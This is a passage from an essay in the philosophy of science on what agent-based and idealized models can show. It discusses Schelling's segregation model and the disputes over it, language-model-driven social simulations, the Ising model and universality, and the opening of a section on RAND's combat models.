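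Zollman's model only suggests a possible explanation of the ulcer case, and it fits that case poorly in a way that changing the model's numbers would not reveal. In the simulation, every experiment is sound, and the agents go wrong only through bad luck, which more trials of the same kind would correct. Palmer went wrong because his method was flawed. A few isolated researchers repeating his procedure would also have found no bacteria, because they would have needed a different way to look for them.

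## Schelling's segregation model: suggesting a cause or showing one

The most famous agent-based model is much older than Zollman's, and its inventor ran it by hand. The economist Thomas Schelling described it for RAND in *Models of Segregation* (1969) and then in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). He asked how far the choices of individual households could divide a city by race. He deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organized discrimination and differences in income. He was willing to rank household choice third among the three causes, but wrote that "even third place deserves attention" with something as important as racial segregation in the United States.

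### Stars and zeros

Schelling scattered 138 households of two kinds, stars and zeros, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns and left the other squares empty. A household's neighbours are those on the eight squares around it, and it wants at least a certain share of them to be its own kind. If the share is too low, the household moves to the nearest empty square where it is high enough. The moves continue until everyone is content or has nowhere better to go. He told readers to try it themselves with pennies and nickels.

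Suppose that every household wants at least a third of its neighbours to be like itself. A star with five neighbours, two of them stars, is content, because two out of five is 40 per cent. Then one of those two stars moves away. The first star now has one like neighbour out of four, or 25 per cent, so it moves too, and the star it leaves behind loses a neighbour in turn. Its arrival elsewhere can also unsettle people. A zero with three neighbours, one of them a zero, has exactly a third. If the star moves in next door, the zero has one out of four and wants to leave. (Schelling's own rule for demands of about a third was a little looser. It accepted one like neighbour out of four, so in his version both households would have stayed.)

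Schelling first had every household demand that at least half its neighbours be like itself. At the start, 43 of the 138 households were discontented, and on average about half of a household's neighbours were of its own kind. When the moves stopped, five-sixths of the average zero's neighbours were zeros, and four-fifths of the average star's were stars, zeros and stars being the two kinds of household. The number of households with no neighbour of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. When he started from the same position but moved the households in a different order, about two-thirds ended up with no neighbour of the other kind.

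No household in Schelling's model seeks segregation. If the two kinds of household, stars and zeros, alternated like the colours of a checkerboard, everyone would have equal numbers of both kinds of neighbour and no reason to move. But each household looks only for a square that suits itself, and nothing in the process leads to the alternating pattern.

In Schelling's own trials, very mild preferences produced only what he called "slight" segregation, though accounts of the model often say they produce extreme segregation. Households that wanted about a third of their neighbours to be like themselves ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When they wanted half, the ratio was above four to one. Segregation rose steeply as the demand increased from about 35 to 50 per cent, because higher demands make more households discontented at the start, lead each of them to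 move to a more uniform neighbourhood, and cause each move to set off more moves. Schelling warned that he had run too few trials to generalize from. Still, a household that wants half its neighbours to be like itself only wants not to be outnumbered, and most people would not expect that to divide a city so sharply.

### Is the board a possible city?

In *Credible Worlds* (2000), the economist Robert Sugden argues that models like Schelling's describe counterfactual worlds that the modeller has made up. He does not regard Schelling's board as a simplified picture of Chicago. He argues that we can draw conclusions about the real world from such a model only by inductive inference. People who have studied segregation in several cities may draw conclusions about a city they haven't studied. Sugden thinks we can reason from an imaginary city in a similar way, with more confidence the more credible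 it is as an account of what could have been true.

A city could become divided because households dislike being outnumbered. It could also become divided if nobody minded who lived next door but estate agents showed black buyers only the houses in black districts. Both explanations are credible, so we can't use credibility alone to decide which city is more like Detroit.

Schelling found another possible explanation for segregation in his own model. In one trial, each household wanted three neighbours of its own kind and didn't care how many of the other kind there were. The result was about as segregated as one of the boards on which everyone demanded that half their neighbours be of their own kind. So even if we knew that private choices had divided a city, we could not tell from the pattern what people wanted, as Schelling himself pointed out.

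Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, notes that Sugden bases the inference on "some significant similarity between these two worlds." That similarity has to be in how people decide to move, which we can learn only by studying people. The most visible similarity, that the board and many American cities are both divided into large blocks, doesn't help because the rival cities share it.

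### Does it isolate a real cause?

Sugden compares his account with two others in a later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*. According to one, models isolate what a single cause can do in the real world. Mäki defends a similar view using von Thünen's model of farmland.

In *MISSing the World* (2009), Mäki reads the assumptions of Schelling's model as neutralizing other causes so that we can see how preferences alone affect where people live. The model assumes no collective action, no large differences in income or price, no forceful zoning, and no location better than another.

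Mäki thinks that such a model can contain a truth, but only in one part. For von Thünen, that part is the effect of distance from the market. For Schelling, it would be the chain of moves in which each departure or arrival gives somebody else a reason to go. If real households set off such chains, this part is true of them, although no city is a checkerboard. Mäki adds that users cannot tell from the model alone which part to take seriously, so the modeller has to supply a commentary. In his, Schelling wrote that the numbers from his board probably had no counterpart in the living world, but that some comparisons between boards might carry over, such as the effect of making a minority smaller.

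Von Thünen isolated a cause he already knew existed, since nobody doubted that carting grain to market cost money, whereas Schelling made up the rule that his households follow. A chemist who removes the impurities from a sample still has the substance, but removing every other cause of segregation from a model doesn't show that the remaining one exists outside it.

Even if a cause exists, isolating it in a model can give a false idea of its importance. Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, point out that a cause can have a large effect when a modeller adds it to a simulated city with no other source of segregation. If several causes are already at work, adding or removing one usually changes little. For example, if banks and landlords were enough to keep a city divided, it would stay divided even if every resident stopped caring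 who their neighbours were. Schelling's model could then correctly show that preferences can segregate a city without showing how much they contributed to segregation in a real one.

### Can it refute a claim of impossibility?

Till Grüne-Yanoff requires much less of the model. In *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009), he argues that we can learn from a model even if nobody has shown that it resembles a target or isolates a real cause, provided it gives us reason to doubt that something is impossible. Schelling's board is a counterexample to the natural assumption that a sharply divided city must be full of people who want to live apart, much as Zollman's simulation is a counterexample to the idea that sharing more evidence always helps.

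How much Schelling's model refutes depends on the exact claim. One board is enough to refute the claim that the pattern a group produces always matches what its members want. Someone might also believe that American cities could not have become so divided unless many white people wanted them to. That claim is about particular places and people, so the board counts against it only if those people behave roughly like stars and zeros. Roberto Fumagalli answered Grüne-Yanoff in a paper called *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* (2016). The title looks right for the claim about America but goes too far for the general one.

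### Two kinds of how-possibly explanation

This difference between general and particular claims also matters for the most common defence of Schelling, that he gave a how-possibly explanation. The philosopher William Dray introduced the term in 1957 for explanations in history. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, divides how-possibly explanations into two kinds by how much we know about the conditions they depend on.

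An explanation of what actually happened has the form "*p* because *q*, under conditions *c*". In a *causal* how-possibly explanation, the claim is only that *q* could bring about *p* under conditions *c*. We know the conditions, but perhaps not whether they hold in the case that interests us. In an *epistemically opaque* how-possibly explanation, the claim is that *p* could come about because of *q*, but we may not know under what conditions. Šešelja thinks that highly simplified models usually provide only the opaque kind when they first appear.

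In 1971, Schelling's model supported the claim that a city could become segregated because its households avoid being outnumbered. Schelling had found that the two groups did not have to be equal in size, since segregation was greater when one outnumbered the other. But it was unclear whether the result required households to switch suddenly from content to discontent, or whether it would hold if they sometimes moved to places they disliked. James Nguyen has read the model as showing that a city whose residents have weak racial preferences is *susceptible* to segregation. Šešelja replies that Nguyen does not explain what justifies this. The objection is fair, because calling a city susceptible implies that the conditions the result depends on hold there.

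According to Šešelja, modellers can turn an opaque explanation into a causal one by finding out which conditions matter and comparing them with data. Robustness analysis does the first part. For example, Clark and Fossett report that Junfu Zhang proved mathematically that a version of the model segregates even if only one group cares who its neighbours are. Mathematics can't show what real households want, so the comparison with data is still needed.

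### What people say they want

Clark and Fossett used a Los Angeles survey that asked people to design their ideal neighbourhood. Each person received a grid of 15 homes with their own in the middle and filled the others with white, black, Hispanic or Asian households. Sixty per cent of black respondents gave at least three of the eight homes nearest the centre to their own group, as did 66 per cent of Hispanic, 72 per cent of white and 75 per cent of Asian respondents. Few people in any group wanted all eight neighbours to be like themselves, and few wanted none.

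They then simulated a city in much more detail than Schelling's board, with three groups of almost equal size. Houses differed in quality and households differed in income. Each household looked at the 40 homes around it and gave equal weight to the quality of the house, the wealth of the area, and a target for the share of neighbours from its own group. They ran each version 500 times. Segregation was low with a target of 20 per cent and high with a target of 40 per cent, and raising the target further made little difference.

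The jump happens because three groups that each want 40 per cent of a neighbourhood want 120 per cent in total, so no neighbourhood can satisfy all three. When each group wants only 20 per cent, an even mix satisfies everyone, because each group makes up about a third of every neighbourhood.

This clearly improves on Schelling's stars and zeros, because it identifies a condition and compares it with people's survey answers. But the survey asked about an ideal neighbourhood, while Schelling's households move only when their share of similar neighbours falls below a minimum. Someone who would ideally like half their neighbours to be similar may still be happy with a quarter.

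Clark and Fossett argue that black Americans' wish for evenly mixed neighbourhoods could produce a very segregated city. Earlier surveys found that most black respondents liked neighbourhoods that were half black and half white. If a city has 1,000 households, 200 of them black, and every black household lives in such a neighbourhood, then 200 white households share those neighbourhoods and the other 600 live in areas with no black residents. Demographers measure segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the share of either group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix as the city. Here 150 of the 200 black households would have to move, so the index is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

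This works only if black households insist on their ideal. If they would also accept neighbourhoods that are 80 per cent white, the whole city can mix evenly.

### A dispute over the shape of preferences

Households in Schelling's model are content if at least 50 per cent of their neighbours are of their own kind, and they see no difference between 51 per cent and 100. In *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change*, which won three prizes, Bruch and Mare (2006) asked whether the model's result depends on this sudden jump from discontented to content. They simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15 per cent of them empty, with equal numbers of black and white households. In some simulations every household followed Schelling's threshold. In others every household had a smooth preference, so that each extra neighbour of its own kind made a place slightly more attractive. Bruch and Mare reported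 that only the threshold produced high segregation. They also found that the preferences people expressed in surveys looked smooth, and concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain the segregation of American cities.

Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008) rebuilt Bruch and Mare's model in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* and got different results. They suspected their own program at first, so they wrote it twice, with different programmers and programming languages. Neither version reproduced Bruch and Mare's results.

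The dispute was about how often households act against their preferences. In Bruch and Mare's model, a household's chance of choosing a home is proportional to e^(*βF*), where *F* is how attractive the neighbourhood is, from 0 to 1, and *β* is how much that counts compared with luck. If *β* is 0, households choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose what they like best. Bruch and Mare's main results used a *β* of 1, which they described as allowing a small probability of moving somewhere undesirable. Van de Rijt and colleagues calculated that, for a household with the threshold preference, this probability is 1 / (1 + e), or 27 per cent, when half the empty homes are in undesirable areas. That is about one move in four.

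A miniature city from Bruch and Mare's own appendix shows why this matters. It has two neighbourhoods and starts with all the black households in one and all the white households in the other. Let *m* be the share of each group that lives on its original side. If preferences are smooth, the share in the next round is:

*m*′ = e^(*βm*) / (e^(*βm*) + e^(*β*(1 − *m*)))

| Round | Share on its original side, *β* = 1 | Share on its original side, *β* = 3 |
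|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 56% | 93% |
| 4 | 53% | 93% |

When *β* is 1, some households move to the other side by chance. This makes that side slightly more attractive to the rest of their group, more of them follow, and the two groups eventually mix completely. When *β* is 3, too few households cross over to start this process. Van de Rijt and colleagues proved that the threshold is *β* = 2. In the full model, too, smooth preferences led to high segregation once they were strong enough compared with chance.

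Bruch and Mare then found an error in their computer code. In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation* (2008), they withdrew the claim that smooth preferences don't produce segregation and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation. They kept the claim that, when preferences are weak, a threshold produces more segregation than a smooth preference does. Van de Rijt and colleagues had reported that strong smooth preferences lead to more segregation than a threshold. Bruch and Mare ran the model for longer and found that both lead to the same level of segregation, but the threshold takes longer.

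Bruch and Mare's corrected simulations also used answers from a 1992 survey in Detroit, and these results seem to me the most informative part of the exchange. White respondents liked a neighbourhood more the whiter it was. Black respondents preferred mixed neighbourhoods, and at least 85 per cent of them were willing to live in any neighbourhood that was between 29 and 86 per cent white. The simulated city became highly segregated when households followed their own group's preferences, and segregation was very high when everyone had the white respondents' preferences. When everyone had the black respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity was only about 0.1.

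Van de Rijt and colleagues found that even people who prefer diversity can segregate, but the households in their model liked an exact half-and-half mix best and leaned slightly towards their own group when they could not get it. Black respondents in Detroit were content with a wide range of mixtures, so a few arrivals or departures would give them little reason to move. Bruch and Mare argue that this tolerance keeps a mixed neighbourhood stable.

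Schelling's result therefore held, but the surveys do not support the surprising part of it. His board became famous for showing that fairly tolerant households could divide a city. In the Detroit simulations, the city divided because white households wanted white neighbours, as most people would have guessed without a model.

### What it would take to show a cause

Schelling's model does not establish that preferences divided any real city. Farrell (2008), in *Collective Action and Racial Segregation*, quotes a colleague's objection that American neighbourhood segregation was "actively enforced and collectively sustained" rather than an accidental result of innocent choices. One of the means was the racial covenant, a deed clause that barred owners from selling to black buyers. An online note, *The Schelling Model* (2012), calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything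 to do with the origins of American segregation.

The model is a poor account of how segregation began, because it leaves out the enforcement, but a better account of why segregation might outlast enforcement. Schelling noted that if a city is already fully divided and nobody is willing to be in a very small minority, nobody will move first, so the division is stable. Clark and Fossett similarly doubt that ending discrimination would quickly integrate American cities while people want the neighbours they say they want. Their warning is reasonable, but a simulation built from survey answers cannot show how large the effect of those preferences would be.

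Better evidence has to come from what people do. Card, Mas and Rothstein, in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, tested a prediction drawn from Schelling's ideas, that white residents start to leave in large numbers once the minority share of a neighbourhood passes a critical level. They found such tipping points in a broad sample of American cities in each of three decades. This is good evidence that white households respond to one another's moves, or to the same change in the neighbourhood, but it doesn't show why they leave. They might dislike their new neighbours, expect house prices to fall, or be following an estate agent's advice to sell quickly.

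To show that preferences keep a particular city segregated, researchers would need to follow individual households and see whether they leave when the mix of their neighbors changes, after allowing for prices, schools and crime. They would also need to measure how often landlords, agents and lenders turn people away. Ideally, they would compare places where discrimination fell by similar amounts but preferences differed. If the places with more tolerant residents became more mixed, that would be strong evidence that preferences are part of the cause. Until researchers do this for a given city, Schelling's model only suggests a cause of its segregation.

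### Agents that use language models

Some researchers now hope to make simulated people more lifelike with language models, the programs behind chatbots. The researcher gives each agent details such as a name, a job and a family, tells it who lives nearby and asks whether it wants to move, instead of writing a rule for when it moves. The researcher doesn't have to choose between a threshold and a smooth preference, and the agents can give reasons that sound like a real householder's.

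Larooij and Törnberg reviewed simulations of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Many of the studies tested their agents only by judging whether their behaviour seemed believable, and even the most careful tests did not show that a simulation was good enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, partly because it is hard to trace why an agent made a decision. Anthis and colleagues are more hopeful in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They worry that the agents are too alike and too eager to please, but they think such problems can be solved. For now, they recommend the simulations mainly as a source of suggestions, in pilot and exploratory studies.

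Agents run by a language model do not support stronger conclusions about segregation just because they sound realistic. Unlike the stars and zeros in Schelling's model, they may also be repeating a textbook result, because the language model's training text almost certainly included descriptions of his work. Researchers can test for this by rewording the instructions, using a different language model, or replacing race with an invented distinction. If the agents still segregate, researchers have to compare their moves with those of real families, just as with Schelling's households.

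## The Ising model: a crude model that gives the right numbers

Physicists use a grid much like Schelling's, called the Ising model. Each site has one of two values, and what happens there depends only on the neighboring sites. Its inventor meant it to represent a magnet, but it is a poor picture of a magnet and a worse one of a boiling liquid. Yet a number calculated from it agrees closely with measurements on real fluids. A theory that resembles a fluid much more closely gets the same number badly wrong.

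### One grid, several materials

A magnet suddenly loses its pull when someone heats it past a certain temperature. Quanta Magazine traces the model to the German physicist Wilhelm Lenz, who set out in 1920 to understand why, and who imagined a magnet as a lattice of little arrows. Each arrow points up (*s* = +1) or down (*s* = −1). A pair of neighbours contributes −*J* to the energy if the two arrows agree and +*J* if they disagree, so the total, added up over all neighbouring pairs, is:

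*E* = −*J* Σ *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ

The probability of any arrangement is proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature. When the grid is cold, low-energy arrangements are by far the most probable, so nearly all the arrows line up and the grid is magnetized. When it is hot, about half the arrows point up and half point down.

The same two values can also stand for liquid and gas, or for the atoms of two metals in an alloy, as TU Graz's *The Ising model* notes. For a fluid, "up" means that a small cell of space contains a molecule and "down" means it is empty. Suppose molecules in neighbouring cells attract each other with energy ε. The number of molecules in a cell is *n* = (1 + *s*)/2, so the product *n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ for two neighbours contains the term *s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ/4. The fluid is therefore the same model with *J* = ε/4, apart from some terms that only count molecules.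 A mostly full grid is a liquid, and a mostly empty one is a vapour.

Lenz gave the problem to his student Ernst Ising, who in 1925 solved it for a single row of arrows. He found that the row does not stay magnetized at any temperature above absolute zero, and he wrongly concluded that a three-dimensional grid would not either. In a row, turning over a stretch of arrows creates two disagreements, one at each end. This takes an energy of 4*J* however long the stretch is, so heat can always do it. On a flat grid, turning over a square patch *L* sites wide creates 4*L* disagreements and takes 8*LJ*, so large patches are hard to turn. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the flat grid exactly and showed that it stays magnetized up to *kT* = 2.269*J*.

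### One step of the simulation

Physicists study the three-dimensional grid largely by computer. They can't go through every arrangement, because even a flat grid of 100 by 100 sites has 2^10,000 of them, a number with about 3,000 digits. A Monte Carlo simulation uses random numbers to sample the arrangements instead.

In one common version, the computer picks a site at random and calculates how much the energy would change if the arrow there flipped. If the energy would fall or stay the same, the arrow flips. If it would rise by Δ*E*, the arrow flips with probability e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*).

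An up arrow on a flat grid might have three neighbours up and one down. Its four pairs then contribute −3*J* + *J* = −2*J* to the energy. Turning the arrow over would change this to +2*J*, an increase of 4*J*. At *kT* = 2.27*J*, the probability of turning it is e^(−4/2.27), or 17 per cent. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, turns the arrow if the number is below 0.17, and picks another site.

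| Neighbours that agree | Energy cost of turning | Chance at *kT* = 1.5*J* | Chance at *kT* = 2.27*J* | Chance at *kT* = 5*J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8*J* | 0.5% | 3% | 20% |
| 3 | 4*J* | 7% | 17% | 45% |
| 2 or fewer | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After millions of such steps, the simulation has visited the arrangements roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so the researcher can average the magnetization over those visits.

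### The critical point and its exponent

If someone heats water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid expands and the vapour above it gets denser. At 374°C the two have the same density and the boundary between them disappears. This is water's critical point. The difference in density between liquid and vapour corresponds to the magnetization of the grid, which also shrinks to nothing at a critical temperature, *T*c. Close to that temperature, both follow a rule of the same form:

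difference ∝ (1 − *T*/*T*c)^β

The number β, called a critical exponent, measures how abruptly the difference vanishes. If β is small, most of the difference remains until very near the critical point. (This β is unrelated to the *β* in the segregation models.)

The main rival to the grid as a theory of fluids is the van der Waals equation:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

Here *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas and *R* a constant, while *a* allows for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the space they take up. The molecules in this theory fly about, collide and attract one another, much as real ones do. The last column of the table shows the difference in density when the fluid is 0.01 per cent below its critical temperature, assuming the difference is 100 units at 1 per cent below.

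| System | Exponent | Difference left |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Waals theory | 0.5 | 10 |
| Flat Ising grid | 0.125 | 56 |
| Three-dimensional Ising grid | about 0.326 | 22 |
| Real fluids, by measurement | about 0.32 to 0.33 | 22 to 23 |

There was some evidence of this long before anyone could explain it. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, from neon to methane, dividing each density by its value at the critical point. The results all fell close to a single curve with an exponent of about a third.

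The van der Waals theory fails because it treats each molecule as if it were affected only by the average density of the whole fluid. Near the critical point, a real fluid contains droplets and bubbles of many sizes, some large enough to scatter light and make the fluid look milky. Similar patches form on the grid, where each site is affected by its actual neighbours. The grid is more realistic than the van der Waals theory in the one respect that matters for the exponent.

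The grid can't be used to predict that water's critical point is at 374°C and xenon's at about 17°C, because those temperatures depend on how strongly the molecules attract each other. It is also less accurate for some of the materials Lenz had in mind. *Idealizations and analogies* (2021) gives nickel as an example of a magnet that the model represents, but measurements on nickel usually give an exponent closer to 0.37. The atomic magnets in nickel can point in almost any direction, not just up or down, and a model whose arrows can do the same gives a more accurate exponent.

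### Why most of the detail drops out

In the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson built on an idea of Leo Kadanoff's to explain why such different systems share an exponent. The main step in his method, called the renormalization group, is to describe a system at coarser and coarser resolution.

We can divide a picture of the three-dimensional grid into blocks two sites wide, so that each block contains eight arrows. We replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of the eight do, settling ties at random. We then shrink the new picture so that the blocks are as far apart as the sites used to be, and work out the rule the block arrows follow, which is how strongly each block tends to agree with the blocks around it. Then we repeat these steps on each new grid.

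If the original grid was slightly above the critical temperature, its patches of agreement are small and average out, so each new picture looks hotter than the last. If it was slightly below, each new picture looks colder. At exactly the critical temperature there are patches of every size, so the blurred picture looks much like the original. After enough rounds, the rule for the blocks stops changing.

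Suppose we change a detail at the start, for example by making each arrow also tend weakly to agree with its diagonal neighbours. This shifts the critical temperature. But two large blocks meet along a whole face, where the diagonal pairs add only a little to the existing agreement. The altered grid ends up at the same final rule, and so does a fluid of real molecules. Physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class.

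The exponent comes from how a grid slightly off its critical temperature moves away from the final rule. In three dimensions, each doubling of the block size makes the grid look about 3.0 times as far from its critical temperature, and makes its magnetization, in the units of the new blocks, about 1.43 times as large. A grid that is three times as far from its critical temperature must therefore have 1.43 times the magnetization:

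3^β = 1.43, so β = ln 1.43 / ln 3 ≈ 0.326

The figures 3.0 and 1.43 depend only on the final rule, so every system that reaches that rule has the same exponent. The exponent still depends on the features that survive the blurring: the number of dimensions, whether the arrows have two directions or many, and whether the forces act only over short distances.

This is much stronger than the robustness analysis of Volterra's fish, where ecologists changed assumptions one at a time and could show only that the result survived the changes they had tried. The averaging covers a whole range of details at once, including ones nobody has thought of, so an experimenter with a new fluid of simple molecules has good reason to expect 0.326 before measuring it.

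### Hughes's three steps, twice over

Hughes discussed this model in *The Ising model, computer simulation, and universal physics* (1999), two years after his paper on Galileo's diagram. He begins by noting that an anthology of eighteen essays on recent physics has only one index entry for computers and computer simulation, and that this entry points to a description of the Ising model.

A simulation of a fluid fits his three steps if we go through them twice. First, numbers in the computer's memory denote the arrows of the grid, running the program demonstrates how the arrows behave, and the researcher interprets the average it prints as the grid's magnetization. Then the grid denotes the fluid, and the researcher interprets the magnetization as a difference in density.

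Keeping the two rounds apart helps to locate mistakes. If the program has a bug, the grid is too small or the run stops too early, the researcher learns something false about the grid. Bruch and Mare's coding error was of this kind. A researcher may also understand the grid correctly but wrongly apply the results to nickel, which is a mistake about the target.

The simulation also poses a problem for Hartmann's definition, on which a simulation imitates one process by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* reports that Hughes objected to this definition. When the computer empties a cell in a Monte Carlo run, a molecule vanishes from the grid, which no molecule in a fluid does. The program only collects likely arrangements, so the order of its steps doesn't represent a sequence of events in the fluid. The definition would have to be broadened to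 cover runs that imitate the states a system can be in but not how it moves between them.

### What explains the shared exponent?

Nobody disputes the figure of 0.326. Philosophers disagree about whether such a crude model explains anything, and if so, how.

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a model like the Ising grid explains because we can show separately why the details that distinguish systems in a whole class from one another are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour. The averaging over blocks is one way to show this. For such models, they reject the more common view that a model explains when it gets the important causes right and distorts only things that don't matter.

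One of Batterman and Rice's examples is a simulated fluid made of point particles that hop along the lines of a grid and bounce off one another. It flows much like a real liquid and shares three features with real liquids: particles affect only others nearby, collisions conserve particles and momentum, and no direction is special, because the grid is symmetrical enough. Batterman and Rice think it would be strange to call these features causes of the flow. They also think that the fact that the simulation and real liquids share these features needs explaining, so it can't explain why they flow alike.

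Marc Lange replied in 2015 that their account risks becoming the one they reject. If a model explains a fluid because both belong to the same universality class, then it explains the fluid through a feature they share. He also pointed out that sharing a class works in both directions. The grid and xenon are in the same class, yet nobody uses xenon to explain the grid.

In *Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2022), Travis McKenna defends Batterman and Rice by arguing that Lange has mistaken what they want to explain. According to McKenna, Lange thinks they are relating a model to one particular target, but they are asking why many different systems behave alike.

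This helps because there are two questions. One is why xenon has an exponent of 0.326 and not some other number. Any answer has to include features that xenon shares with the grid, since changing them changes the exponent. For example, a fluid confined to two dimensions would have an exponent of 0.125. These features may not cause the exponent in the way that a spark causes a fire, but the exponent depends on them, and Lange seems right that they help explain it. The other question is why xenon and methane have the same exponent although their molecules are so different. Batterman and Rice are right that a list of shared features doesn't answer this until somebody shows that the differences don't affect the exponent.

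The grid explains little by itself in either case. *Idealizations and analogies* observes that the grid's critical temperature is a reason to use it to represent magnets, but that physicists explain the shared exponents in another way. In 1945, anyone with a fast enough computer could have found that the grid's exponent matched Guggenheim's curve, but they would have had no explanation for the coincidence.

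### Does understanding require truth?

This argument is part of a wider one about whether people can understand the world through representations they know to be false. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that to understand something is to grasp a correct explanation of it. He accepts idealized models as long as their falsehoods concern things that make no difference to what is being explained. For instance, gas molecules are not perfect spheres, but their real shapes have no effect on how the pressure of a gas changes with its volume, so a model with spheres can give a correct explanation.

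Elgin (2022) argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* that falsehoods in models are often useful, whereas this view treats them as merely harmless. She thinks a good model reveals a pattern because it is inaccurate, and that a fuller description would hide the pattern. Her example is a dripping tap. Physicists treat the narrow neck of water just before a drop breaks off as a line with no width, and they ignore gravity. This shows why drops of very different liquids have the same shape at the moment they break. An exact calculation of the motion of all the water, including gravity and the shape of the nozzle, would give the shape of that drop, but it would not show that gravity was irrelevant or that oil would form the same shape.

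Angela Potochnik agrees that science will keep using idealizations, because nature is very complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks the second reason understates their value. She compares models to calculus and to telescopes, which let people see what the naked eye can't, rather than to spectacles, which correct a defect.

The Ising model is a good example for Elgin's view. Perfect simulations of every molecule in a flask of xenon and a flask of methane would both produce the exponent, but neither would show why the two fluids share it. To see why, people need a model that leaves out the molecules. They can then understand that the exponent depends almost entirely on the dimensions, the number of directions and the range of the forces, which is true of the real fluids. Elgin seems right that people come to understand this through a model that isn't true, and Strevens seems right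 that what they understand is true.

Collin Rice, who co-wrote the paper on minimal models, would object to this division. He argues that the distortions in many models are too entangled for anyone to sort the true parts from the false ones. He has a point about the Ising model, since nobody can remove its grid and keep the rest. Without sites and neighbours there is no model left. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* he proposes a different test, that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a system if the two are in the same universality class. But to establish that they are, scientists have to find out which features determine the class, so Strevens can accept the test as a way to find what makes a difference. The test also establishes which of the model's conclusions to trust, even if nobody can divide its assumptions into true and false.

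### Checking an idealization without undoing it

An older idea is that scientists justify an idealization by removing it. They put the air resistance or friction back and check whether the result still holds. Philosophers call this de-idealization. Critics say this standard is too high, since nobody has a complete description of anything to go back to, and Potochnik adds that scientists rarely try to de-idealize their models.

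Two recent papers look for something less demanding. King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, argues that a simpler model can stand in for a fuller one if the fuller model explains the phenomenon, the simpler model results from leaving out or lumping together parts of the fuller one, and the phenomenon still follows from the simpler model. His example is the muon, a short-lived particle. In the standard theory of particle physics, it decays by way of another particle, the W boson, which is about 760 times heavier. An older theory by Enrico Fermi leaves out the W boson and lets the light particles interact directly at a point. This changes the muon's calculated lifetime by only around one part in a million, so Fermi's theory can still explain it. Physicists know from the fuller theory that the omission is safe.

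The Ising grid does not meet King's conditions as a model of water, because omitting details cannot turn moving, V-shaped molecules into a stack of identical boxes. Water and the grid look alike only after someone has blurred them both. King presents his conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so this doesn't refute him, but the grid does need a different defence.

Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that scientists can justify a model by showing that it comes close enough, for the purpose at hand, to something more realistic, which may be idealized too. The simplest of their several cases is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which is the van der Waals equation with *a* and *b* set to zero. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4 per cent. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure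 about 60 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does. Comparing the two equations shows where the simpler law is safe to use, even though the van der Waals equation is also false.

Sometimes the more realistic description is separate from the model rather than a corrected version of it. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists suspected that the singularities inside them, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite, came from that assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities form without it, but they had to define a singularity differently, as a place where the path of a particle or a ray of light comes to an end. Luo and Chua consider the two definitions close enough for the proof to support the older models.

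They also count agreement with measurements as a check. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus like a planet, gave nearly the right value for a constant that determines the colours of light hydrogen emits. This won the model early support, but physicists later abandoned it. So a matching number is weak support if nobody knows why it matches. The Ising grid also gives a matching number, but in its case Wilson explained why.

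Treating the grid as infinite is an idealization that seems impossible to remove, because strictly only an infinite grid has a critical point. On a finite grid, the average size of the magnetization shrinks smoothly as the temperature rises and doesn't vanish at any exact temperature. Batterman has argued that physicists can't do without infinity here. Luo and Chua side with those who reply that a large finite number is enough. A cup of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, and with that many the change is so steep that no instrument could distinguish it from a perfectly sharp one.

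Researchers have also used the model for earthquakes, proteins, brains and racial segregation, according to Quanta Magazine. A city has perhaps a few hundred neighbourhoods, so researchers can average over larger and larger blocks only a few times. Its residents respond not only to the people next door but also to schools, prices and news from the other side of town. Unless somebody shows that such details have little effect on a city's large-scale patterns, or measures an exponent there, the Ising model is no better evidence about segregation than Schelling's pennies and nickels.

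## Combat models at RAND: advising decisions with a model that cannot be validated

Analysts who modelled a war between NATO and the Soviet Union had no measurements of such a war to compare with their results, whereas physicists can compare the Ising model's exponent with measurements on real fluids. RAND built and used many such combat models for the American armed forces. Some of its own researchers criticised the models sharply and asked what advice an analyst could honestly give with a model that nobody could test.

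### Why nobody could check the models

Validating a model means testing whether it agrees with its target well enough for its intended use. During the Second World War, scientists advising the military worked on questions such as how many ships to put in a convoy. They knew the equipment and had a definite objective, and their suggestions were often demonstrably better than existing practice, according to *Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957). By the 1950s RAND was helping the Air Force design forces for wars five to fifteen years away. Its analysts had to guess the weapons, the enemy's plans and sometimes what their own side would want to achieve.

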